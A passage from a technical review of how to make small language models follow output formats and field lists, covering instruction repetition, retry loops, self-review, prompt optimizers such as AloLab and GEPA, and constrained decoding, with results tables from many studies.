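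The instruction could appear in the system prompt, before the question, after it, or in any combination of these places.

| Place of the instruction | Responses that passed all eight checks |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 92.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% |
| System prompt and before the question | 91.5% |
| System prompt and after the question | 94.5% |
| Before and after the question | 93.5% |
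| All three | 93.2% |

The average pass rate was 90.2% with one copy and 93.2% with two, which is 30.2% fewer failures. The share of correct medical answers stayed at 60.2%, so the repetition improved the form of the responses but not their accuracy. The pass rate rose for all seven models, but the increase was statistically significant for only three.

Placement mattered about as much as repetition. Moving a single copy of the instruction from the system prompt to just before the question raised the pass rate by 3.8 points, more than the average gain from adding a second copy. The best results came from keeping the instruction in the system prompt and repeating it after the question. A third copy brought no further gain.

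Repeating the instruction also made one violation more common. The share of responses that committed to an answer too early, which the instruction prohibited, rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. Repetition can therefore improve compliance with one part of an instruction while reducing compliance with another.

Some of the improvement was too slight for a person to notice. Lavrenko selected 30 pairs of responses in which only the version with two copies of the instruction had passed the program's checks. A rater who did not know which was which preferred that version in 10 pairs and saw no difference in the other 20. Lavrenko had set a target of 28 preferences in advance.

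Small differences in form can still matter to a program that acts on the output. Lavrenko also added the second copy to a system that edits a model's reasoning as the model writes it. The system's success rate rose from 84.2% to 97.1% on one medical task but fell from 78.6% to 73.8% on another.

### Using reminders with small models

The positive results for repetition come from Llama 2 70B, hosted models, and models with at least 12 billion parameters. The evidence from small models is mixed. Increasing attention to a short instruction greatly improved Qwen2.5-0.5B, while restating a long list of conditions made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. The length of the reminder could explain the difference, though the two tests also differ in task and method. A short reminder is safer to try first because it takes little space and gives the model less text to echo.

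In data extraction, a developer can often avoid drift. The council's messages do not depend on each other, so the software can start a new conversation for each one, containing only the instruction and that message. If the council has to process messages in batches to save time, it can compare the error rate of the first few records in each batch with that of the last few, and shorten the batches if the last few have a higher rate.

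A chatbot needs the earlier conversation, so a reminder is more useful there. The full rules can stay in the system prompt, with a one-line reminder after the resident's latest message, such as "Reply in Portuguese and discuss only street problems." The software should remove old reminders from the history so they do not accumulate. Developers should test the reminder's wording separately, since even moving a number to the end of a sentence lowered compliance in experiments by Zhan and colleagues.

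Li and colleagues' method for measuring drift can also test a reminder. The developer records realistic conversations, inserts the same test question at the first, fifth and tenth turns, and scores the replies with and without the reminder. If compliance is equally low at every turn, the instruction itself needs work. Detecting an improvement in compliance from 80% to 90% takes about 200 conversations for each version, roughly six times as many as in Xiang's test.

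## Checking, retrying and rewriting the prompt automatically

Software can check each output of a small model and ask again when the check fails. It can also pass the failures to a stronger model, which rewrites the prompt. The accuracy of the check limits how well both methods work.

### The retry loop

For the council's messages, the loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a record.
2. A program parses the record and compares its keys and values with the schema.
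3. If the record fails, the software asks again, either with the same prompt or with the error message added.
4. The loop stops when a record passes or the model has used a fixed number of tries. In the second case, the software sets the message aside for a person.

If each try passes with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

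If each try independently has a 70% chance of passing, up to three tries give a valid record for 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, of messages. Messages take 1.39 tries on average, since 30% need a second and 9% a third. Out of 10,000 messages, about 270 would still have no valid record.

In practice, some messages are harder than others, so the tries are not independent. Suppose the model always fails on 20% of messages, perhaps because they contain quotation marks that break the JSON, and passes 87.5% of the time on the rest. The first try still succeeds 70% of the time overall. But three tries raise the success rate only to 79.8%, leaving about 2,000 messages without a valid record, and no number of tries can raise the rate above 80%.

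A developer can tell these cases apart by checking how many second tries pass. If failures are independent, 70% would pass, the same rate as for first tries. In the mixed case, only 29% would.

If the software always picks the most probable token, resending the same prompt produces the same output, so a retry would not remove Gemma 2 9B's constant code fences in *When Correct Isn't Usable*. Adding an error message changes the prompt, so it can end a repeated fault, as it did for most of the fenced records in Verma's study. Random sampling helps with less regular failures, as it did for Qwen3-4B on IFEval++.

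Retrying cannot repair a value that is allowed but wrong, because such a record passes the check and ends the loop.

### Programs and models as checkers

An outside check can greatly improve a small model's results. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025), models had to write text strings that met stated requirements. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 25.8% of the time on its own and 55.5% of the time when a program that already contained the correct rules checked its answers.

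A developer might ask the model to judge its own output against constraints that code cannot check. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) points out that such a judge may accept a text in one run and reject it in the next. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models overestimated how well their own code met the constraints.

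The evidence on small models is mostly indirect, but it gives little support for self-checking. Dong and colleagues found that a small model's confidence predicted its compliance barely better than guessing. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 240 conversations whose constraints changed as they went on. When a system prompt told the model to list the constraints in force before each answer, its lists exactly matched the true set only 0.3% of the time. An exact match is a strict standard, but the model left out rules, which it then could not use the list to check. It also invented rules from the content of the task, and the success score for its answers fell by 0.19.

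Asking about one constraint at a time may work better. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow five constraints when writing recipes. The model obeyed them and could report on them when asked directly, but could not list them on request.

*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) describes a self-review method called Re5. A stronger model first splits the request into a task and its constraints. The model under test then answers, checks its answer for structural faults such as repetition, judges each constraint with a separate question, and edits the parts that fail. A program counts the length because the model does this badly. Park stopped after three rounds, when quality no longer improved. When the model judged all constraints in a single prompt, the share of reviews that produced a usable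 score fell from 97.3% to 52.7%.

Re5 was tested on Llama 3.3 70B, so its results are not evidence that small models can review themselves. After Park trained the model on 11,686 responses that had improved by Re5's own scoring, its IFEval accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.3%. With 541 prompts, a difference of this size could be due to chance. A simpler self-review without Re5's safeguards gave 61.4%. The gain was larger on Multi-IF, a test with several turns, where accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.0%. The starting IFEval score is also surprisingly low, since Dong and colleagues measured 92.1% for the same model. When generating responses, Park set a 500-token limit and penalized repeated words, which would explain part of the gap if these settings also applied to the benchmark.

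### Instruction Boosting

A model can also rewrite a flawed response instead of starting again. Researchers at IBM call this Instruction Boosting, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* tests it on ScaledIF, a set of 538 IFEval requests with two to ten instructions each. The researchers screened out direct contradictions, such as requiring a word and also banning it. They compared three main methods:

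- **Detect and repair:** A judge model lists the broken instructions, and the model rewrites the response once.
- **Best of N:** The model writes five rewrites, and the software keeps the one that the judge scores highest.
- **Map-reduce:** The model writes a separate version for each broken instruction, then merges the versions.

Best of N worked best, raising the average share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten. These maximums come from Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.3 70B, both large models. Llama 3.1 8B was the only small model of the five.

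| Llama 3.3 70B, ten instructions | Average share of instructions followed |
|---|---|
| First response | 66% |
| Best of five rewrites, chosen by the judge model | 70% |
| Best of five rewrites, chosen by checking programs | 75% |

The judge was right only 73% of the time, so it often missed the best rewrite. If code can check a constraint, the software should use code instead of the judge to choose the rewrite. Even then, few responses would meet all ten instructions. If failures were independent, a 66% success rate on single instructions would mean meeting all ten in 1.6% of responses, and a 75% rate would mean 5.6%.

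Choosing among five rewrites worked better than choosing among five new responses. This matches the result for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on IFBench, where the trained model did better when it rewrote an existing answer. Adding the judge's explanation of each failure slightly reduced the gain. Some of those explanations were probably wrong, given the judge's accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of error messages from a validator.

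### The conflict score

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* also examines why compliance falls as instructions accumulate. One proposed cause is soft conflict, in which a model can follow two instructions together only with difficulty. An example is to write at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure this, the researchers took each pair of instructions from a prompt, gave the model only that pair with the request, and recorded how often it broke at least one of them. They then combined the results for each prompt:

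conflict score = sum of failure rates over all pairs ÷ number of instructions

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The last column of the table shows the average failure rate for a pair, which is the score divided by one less than the number of instructions.

| Instructions | Average conflict score | Correlation with compliance after boosting | Average failure rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
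| 2 | 0.24 | −0.79 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.63 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.17 | −0.46 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.59 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.03 | −0.37 | 0.23 |

The score rises with the number of instructions because longer prompts contain more pairs of instructions. The average pair is no harder in a prompt with ten instructions than in one with two, as expected, because the researchers made the shorter prompts by removing instructions at random.

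The strong correlation for two instructions is also unsurprising, because the score is then the model's failure rate on those same two instructions. With ten instructions, a correlation of −0.37 means the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in compliance between prompts. Some of that 14% may reflect difficult instructions rather than conflicts, since an instruction the model usually breaks even when given alone raises the failure rate of every pair it belongs to.

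A developer can check whether two instructions conflict by testing each one alone and then both together. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, it should follow both about 81% of the time. A much lower rate for the pair indicates a conflict, and rewording or removing one of the instructions may help more than retrying.

### How AloLab rewrites a prompt

When the same fault keeps returning, fixing the prompt once takes less work than retrying every record. AloLab, a tool from Alomana, fixes prompts automatically. Alomana's own staff tested it in *When Correct Isn't Usable* on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. The model had to return a JSON object with the keys `reasoning` and `answer`.

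AloLab rewrites a small model's system prompt over four rounds and needs no access to the model's parameters. In the first round, the small model attempts practice problems with a short hand-written prompt, and a program checks whether each output is valid and correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large hosted model, reads the successes and failures, describes the patterns and rewrites the prompt, which the small model then uses. After the fourth round, AloLab keeps the prompt that scored best on a separate validation set.

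The table shows the share of test outputs that were both valid and correct. AloLab's figures are averages of five runs.

| Model | GSM8K, hand-written prompt | GSM8K, AloLab | MATH, hand-written prompt | MATH, AloLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% | 8.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% | 0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% | 0% | 34.3% |

For Gemma, the main change was a rule against markdown and code blocks, which raised its GSM8K validation score from zero to about 80% in one round. For Llama on MATH, the hand-written prompt suggested LaTeX, which writes formulas with backslashes. A backslash has a special meaning in JSON, so an answer containing `\sqrt` can make the whole record unreadable. The rewritten prompt asked for plain text such as `sqrt(5)`, and the share of valid records rose from 47.4% to 77.9%. Plain text can be easier for a small model to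 produce than correctly escaped LaTeX.

Llama's GSM8K results barely varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Qwen's results varied much more. In one GSM8K run, a rewrite in the second round stopped Qwen from producing valid JSON, and later rounds did not fix this, so the final result was no better than with the hand-written prompt. In two MATH runs, Qwen wrote extra backslashes that the parser did not recognize, which made most of its answers unusable. The 95% confidence interval for its MATH average is 21% to 48%.

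Results depend heavily on which model rewrites the prompt. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku lowered Llama's GSM8K average from 84.2% to 61.0% and raised the standard deviation to 21.8 points. Three of the five runs ended below 50%, while the other two produced prompts about as good as Sonnet's. A developer with a weak rewriting model should run it several times and compare the results on held-out examples.

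Using the small model as its own rewriter may be worse still. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompt optimizers with Llama models running every step, including the rewriting. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 63.7% to between 48.8% and 59.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 70.1% to between 54.9% and 66.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The study measured correct answers rather than compliance, and its purpose was to promote a competing method.

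### AloLab compared with a tolerant parser

*When Correct Isn't Usable* emphasizes that the models scored 0% before optimization. But that baseline had no system prompt and no request for JSON, so the score is unsurprising. The hand-written prompt is a fairer comparison.

Even then, some of the gains have a simpler explanation. The researchers also used a tolerant parser to look for the answer in outputs that were not valid JSON.

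| Model and test | Hand-written prompt, strict parser | Hand-written prompt, tolerant parser | AloLab, strict parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 0% | 32.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0% | 47.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o (large, hosted), GSM8K | 0% | 95.7% | 95.2% |

Code fences caused all of Gemma's format failures on GSM8K, so a few lines of code that remove the fences would do about as well as the optimized prompt, without any calls to Claude. The same is true of GPT-4o. Qwen did better on MATH with the hand-written prompt and the tolerant parser than with AloLab, although this parser can find an answer in text that has no usable record.

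AloLab's most convincing gains are for Llama. With the optimized prompt, Llama scored 84.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76.9% when it had no system prompt and no format to follow. The new prompt therefore probably helped Llama solve the problems as well as format the answers.

The test does not show that AloLab improves prompts better than a careful person would. The researchers deliberately wrote the starting prompt without looking at any outputs. A developer who read ten of Gemma's answers would see a code fence in each one and could add the same rule by hand.

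A fix that helps one model may not help another. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), 98% of the first responses from Gemma 4 26B, a large model, did not parse. A stricter prompt and more lenient matching raised its F1 score from 0.04 to 0.70. The same changes made almost no difference to three other large models, which did not have the parsing problem.

### GEPA and DSPy on small models

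AloLab is one of many prompt optimizers. DSPy, a widely used Python framework, builds prompts from a description of the inputs and outputs and includes several optimizers. One of the best known is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks one, runs it on a few training examples, and gives the outputs, scores and written feedback to a language model, which proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a validation set. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation example, even if their average is lower. This keeps useful ideas that would be lost by always revising the prompt with the best average. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

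GEPA's gains for small models on IFBench are modest. The Qwen3-8B figures come from Agrawal and colleagues, and the others come from *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Starting prompt | GEPA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 35.0% | 39.1% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 38.6% | 1.7 |

With about 300 test prompts, none of these three gains is clearly beyond chance on its own. Other optimizers did worse on Qwen3-8B. MIPROv2, which can also add worked examples, scored 36.2%, and a version of GEPA that merges successful prompts scored 28.2%, almost 9 points below the starting prompt. *FAPO* (2026) describes an optimizer that first searched for better prompts on IFBench, then changed the sequence of model calls when prompt edits were not enough.

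Gao and colleagues explain why optimization helps on some tasks and not on others. Suppose an optimizer tests N system prompts on one request, with M responses to each. If prompt n succeeds with probability pₙ, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance in the measured scores is:

(N − 1) ÷ N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) ÷ M + (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks as M grows. The second part is real differences between the prompts, and an optimizer can make progress only if these are large enough to distinguish from the noise. With 128 responses per prompt, the second part was large enough on IFBench's training data but not on competition mathematics. Prompts that suited one IFBench request also tended to suit others, so training on all 64 example requests gave better test scores than training on a chosen few.

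Optimized prompts can also become very long. In *PrefPO* (2026), the optimizer TextGrad produced prompts 14.7 times their original length on a difficult subset of IFEval. On a phone, prompts that long would take up memory and slow every request.

### Optimizing a choice between four labels

Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested these methods on a task much closer to a restricted field list. Models had to label each question as law, finance, healthcare or out of scope, and return only the label. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on in-scope questions and one on out-of-scope questions, so a model that does badly on either gets a low score.

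The researchers compared a plain prompt, DSPy's standard prompt, a DSPy search for worked examples, and GEPA. GEPA started from the prompt with examples and used the large hosted model GPT-5.4 to help rewrite it.

| Model | Plain prompt | DSPy standard | DSPy with examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | 67.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
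| Gemma 4 E2B | 93.8 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 54.3 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 |

GEPA was not the best method for any of the seven models, and for five of them it scored lower than the prompt it started from. Examples were best for four models, and the plain prompt was best for two. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

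The models with large gains were those that had rejected too many questions. With the plain prompt, Granite labelled only 37% of in-scope questions correctly but handled 99.7% of out-of-scope questions correctly. Adding examples raised its in-scope accuracy to 95% and lowered its out-of-scope accuracy to 67%. Qwen3.5 2B had not been rejecting too many questions, and examples lowered its out-of-scope accuracy from 91% to 56%. Šléher and colleagues attribute the original failures mainly to trouble following the format, but they do not report how many answers were outside the four labels, so readers cannot tell how many failures were invalid labels and how many were valid but wrong.

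One reason for GEPA's poor results may be that it used only 30 validation examples. When an optimizer tests several prompts on the same small set and keeps the best, part of the winner's lead is luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large a gain would appear even if no new prompt were any better:

apparent gain ≈ σ ÷ √n × √(2 ln k)

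Here n is the number of validation examples, k is the number of prompts tested, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-example score difference between the new and old prompts. With a σ of 0.3 and ten prompts, the apparent gain is about 12 points with 30 examples and 4 points with 300. The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats the prompts as unrelated.

The researchers saw this effect with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model. An optimizer called SkillOpt raised the score by 6 points on its 50 validation problems but by only 0.4 on the test. In a pilot, neither SkillOpt nor GEPA improved a hand-tuned prompt. A developer should therefore compare the old and new prompts on messages that the optimizer never used.

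### Constraints missing from the score

An optimizer may also find a prompt that improves the score by breaking a constraint the score does not include. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model. They planned to repeat the test with an open-weight model but did not. The model already scored 90.8% on IFEval, and the optimizers changed the average by −0.9 to +0.1 points.

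The results were very different on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The starting prompt required only a single JSON object, but the optimizers were scored only on whether the answers were correct, and a tolerant parser extracted those answers. Accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. However, the new prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON, even though nearly all of them still contained the JSON-only rule. Responses were limited to 200 tokens, and 14% to 47% of them ended before any JSON object appeared.

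Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated these cut-off responses and increased accuracy to between 55% and 64%. But a strict parser would still reject 26% to 62% of outputs because they had reasoning before the object, compared with 3% for the starting prompt.

Han and Kim then gave a score of zero to any output that broke a stated requirement. With GEPA and the 200-token limit, the share of strictly valid outputs rose from 19% to 74%, while accuracy fell from 54% to 47%. Under the same rule, MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time. Most outputs from that prompt contained a code fence, so almost all of them scored zero. Removing the fences before scoring would have given MIPROv2 more nonzero scores to use.

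The score should therefore come from the same parser, schema and token limit the finished system will use. If a model answers better after reasoning, the developer can add a field for the reasoning to the record, as AloLab does with its `reasoning` key. The model can then reason first without breaking the rule against text outside the JSON, but the extra field makes each record slower to produce and gives the model another string to escape correctly.

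## Enforcing the list in the decoder

Unlike a prompt, constrained decoding can guarantee that a value comes from the list. The model can still pick the wrong entry, and in some tests small models did so more often when the decoder enforced a schema.

### How masking works

The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the record. It then repeats a loop that Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *JSONSchemaBench*:

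1. The software finds its place in the grammar from the text so far.
2. It marks every token in the model's vocabulary as legal or illegal at that place. These marks are called a mask.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the software sets those of the illegal tokens to zero.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100% again.
5. It picks a token and adds it to the output. The loop ends when it picks the token that marks the end of the text, which is legal only once the record is complete.

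The rescaling is a division:

new probability of a legal token = old probability ÷ α

Here α is the total probability the model gave to all legal tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call it the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*.

Suppose a resident reports a fallen tree, which belongs under `other`, and each value is a single token.

| Value | Before masking | After masking |
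|---|---|---|
| "fallen tree" (not on the list) | 93% | 0% |
| `pothole` | 5% | 71% |
| `other` | 2% | 29% |

If the software always takes the most probable token, it returns `pothole`. That value is on the list, but the record doesn't show that the model strongly preferred "fallen tree", which is not. Without the mask, "fallen tree" would have failed the check, and someone could have corrected it.

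The feasible mass does reveal the problem here, because it is only 0.07. A developer who runs the model locally may be able to record it for each restricted field and send records with low values to a person for review. In Lee's test with ten software tools and "None", blocked probability predicted the loss of correct "None" answers only when it exceeded about 48%. That result is exploratory, but it suggests starting the review with records whose feasible mass is below about half.

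Most values take several tokens, and the mask does not account for how few complete values a token can lead to. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a grammar for five-digit binary strings in which a string that starts with 0 must be 00000, leaving 17 valid strings. A model that assigns every string equal probability should produce 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time, because it picks the first digit before the restriction takes effect. Similarly, if a model begins "potential hazard" with the token "pot", the mask may leave `pothole` as the only way to continue.

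Enforcing a format can also change a number's value. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model about to write 89,000 where commas aren't allowed writes 890000 instead of 89000. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that mismatches between a model's tokens and the units of a grammar can significantly lower accuracy.

### What the decoder can guarantee

| Requirement | Can enforcing a schema guarantee it? |
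|---|---|
| Valid JSON with no text around it | Yes, if the record ends before the token limit |
| All the listed keys and no others | Yes |
| A `problem` value from the list | Yes |
| The right `problem` value | No |
| A `street` that the message names | No |
| A `summary` that stays on the subject | No |
| Agreement between fields, such as a count that matches the length of a list | No |

The guarantees also depend on the engine, the software that turns the schema into masks. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and used most of them to test six engines. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 1B produced a compliant record with each of the four open-source engines, and with a prompt alone.

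| Share of schemas with a compliant record | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |

An engine could fail by rejecting the schema, taking more than 40 seconds to compile it or to generate the record, or letting the model violate the schema. Outlines mostly failed by timing out, often on lists of allowed values or minimum counts. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced some of them loosely. In the official JSON Schema tests, it allowed invalid records in 38 of 45 categories, compared with one for Guidance.

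The Guidance project hosts the benchmark. The results date from January 2025, so the ranking may have changed, but the results are still a good reason to run an ordinary validator on every record, even when the decoder enforces the schema.

Enforcement can slow the model down or speed it up, depending on the engine. Llama 3.1 8B typically took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp's engine, and 6 to 9 with Guidance. Guidance is faster because it fills in tokens that the schema already determines instead of running the model for each one.

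### Valid records with wrong answers

*The Constraint Tax* measures how enforcing a schema changes the answers of three small models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B. Each model answered 1,000 generated problems in each of five output modes, for 15,000 outputs in total. The problems covered two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true/false logic and choosing the details of a tool call.

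The tax is the accuracy that a model loses on the same problems:

tax = max(0, accuracy without enforcement − accuracy with enforcement)

The main comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that allows only the answer. If enforcement improves accuracy, the loss in accuracy counts as zero.

| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
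| Match the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Contain the correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Match the schema and are correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Match the schema but are wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the list in the decoder lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, or 44% of its original level. But many of the lost correct answers were in records that a program could not have used. The share of records that were both correct and usable fell by only one point, which could be due to chance.

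The larger change was in the type of failure. With the prompt alone, 38.5% of outputs failed the schema check, so software could have detected them and retried. With enforcement, almost every wrong answer passed the check.

The small average change in usable records also hides large differences between models. These figures combine several of the paper's tables:

| Usable, correct records | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
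|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24% | 12% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 3% | 19% |

SmolLM2 improved because it had rarely produced a usable record from the prompt alone. Both Qwen models lost at least half of their usable records. In a separate check, the larger Qwen2.5 3B's share of correct answers fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. The Qwen results were similar on a second engine, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed. A developer should therefore test with the engine the finished system will use.

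The effect also varied by task. In arithmetic, correct answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, but usable answers rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. In object tracking, where 98.7% of records were valid without enforcement, usable answers fell from 29.0% to 16.5%.

### The calendar task

Another test in *The Constraint Tax* is closer to filling in the council's record. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. All the entries were valid with and without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema.

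All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and in 102 of them that was the only error. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

Masking alone is unlikely to have caused this. If every record written without enforcement already matched the schema, the mask should have had almost nothing to block, and the two modes should have given nearly the same results with the same prompt and settings. Perhaps the engine also required a particular spacing or order of keys that the schema does not, or the software cleaned up the unenforced records before checking them.

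The prompts may also have differed. The template in the paper does not list the keys, yet all the records produced without enforcement had them, so the model probably received further instructions when enforcement was off. The result shows that turning on enforcement can badly damage a working system, but not that the mask caused the damage.

The paper also reports 91.5% for "delayed packaging", which formats the answer after the model has solved the task. For the calendar, however, this score comes from reformatting records the model had already written without enforcement. It could not have been lower than the original records' score, so it is not independent evidence for the method.

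The main tasks are also synthetic, all three models date from 2024, and the calendar test covers only one of those models. The losses may therefore be larger or smaller with newer models or real messages.

### Whether enforcement harms reasoning

Researchers have disagreed about how format limits affect accuracy since 2024, when Tam, Wu and colleagues published *Let Me Speak Freely?* They tested five models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that format limits lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter limits generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

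Part of the loss arose because, on one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the `answer` key before the `reason` key, so it answered before it had reasoned. Some of the loss occurred even without enforcement. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of school mathematics problems in free text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the keys.

The makers of Outlines, who have a commercial interest in structured output, replied that the comparison was unfair. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON, the keys or any tool. With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on joining last letters when the JSON structure was enforced and 73% when it was only requested. The test has 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers and could be due to chance.

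Geng and colleagues later found similar small gains with Llama 3.1 8B. Enforcement raised its score on school mathematics from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Both tests used a record with a field for reasoning before the answer.

Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick mainly blame the prompt, while Reddy and colleagues blame the decoder. The table shows both studies' results on the same set of competition mathematics problems, plus Lee and colleagues' overall average, which also covers science and logic questions and formats other than JSON.

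| Correct answers | No format | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open-weight models (3B to 32B) | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, SmolLM3 3B, JSON mathematics | 67.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, JSON mathematics | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| Reddy and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |

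The difference probably comes from the schemas. Lee and colleagues gave the model a reasoning field to fill in before the answer, while the example schema that Reddy and colleagues print has only an `answer` key. A model that is only asked for this format can ignore it and work through the problem first, but enforcement makes it answer immediately. In Reddy and colleagues' example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. Under enforcement it returned 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it could write out a solution first, it correctly returned 14.

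This would also explain much of the loss in *The Constraint Tax*, whose main schema had no field for reasoning. In a smaller test of four models, adding a field for a short explanation raised the share of correct records from 26.8% to 36.5%.

Enforcement can still lower small models' scores when the output includes a reasoning field. In the study by Lee and colleagues, it lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but on mathematics in JSON it lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 6.5 points and SmolLM3 3B's by 10.9. Over the same tests, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. The scoring gave credit for correct answers in invalid records, so a program that needs valid JSON could still have received more usable correct answers with enforcement.

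The most recent of these studies, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, includes a proof that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions:

probability with mask = probability without mask ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

Here α₁ to α_T are the feasible masses at the T tokens of the correct answer. None is above 1, so the division never lowers the answer's probability. In the fallen-tree example, the probability of `other` rises from 2% to 29%.

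The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. An answer-only schema can break the second assumption by removing the reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format were the same. Restricting which answers were valid helped more consistently than enforcing the format. For example, requiring exactly four letters in the answer, as well as fixing its format, raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of words. Restricting valid answers is the closest match to a restricted field list, though most of the evidence comes from this one kind of puzzle.

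Two other papers suggest that imposed structure can either harm or help smaller models more than larger ones. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that structured reasoning could be harmless for strong models but severely harmful for weaker ones. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a constraint that fitted the target programming language helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter model.

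### When a list improves the choice

Readers could also misread the effect of enforcement in Lee's tool test. The enforced list made models choose "None" less often when no tool suited the request, but choose the right tool more often when one did.

| Right tool chosen (English) | Free generation | Stopped after the first line | Enforced list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26% | 17% | 43% |
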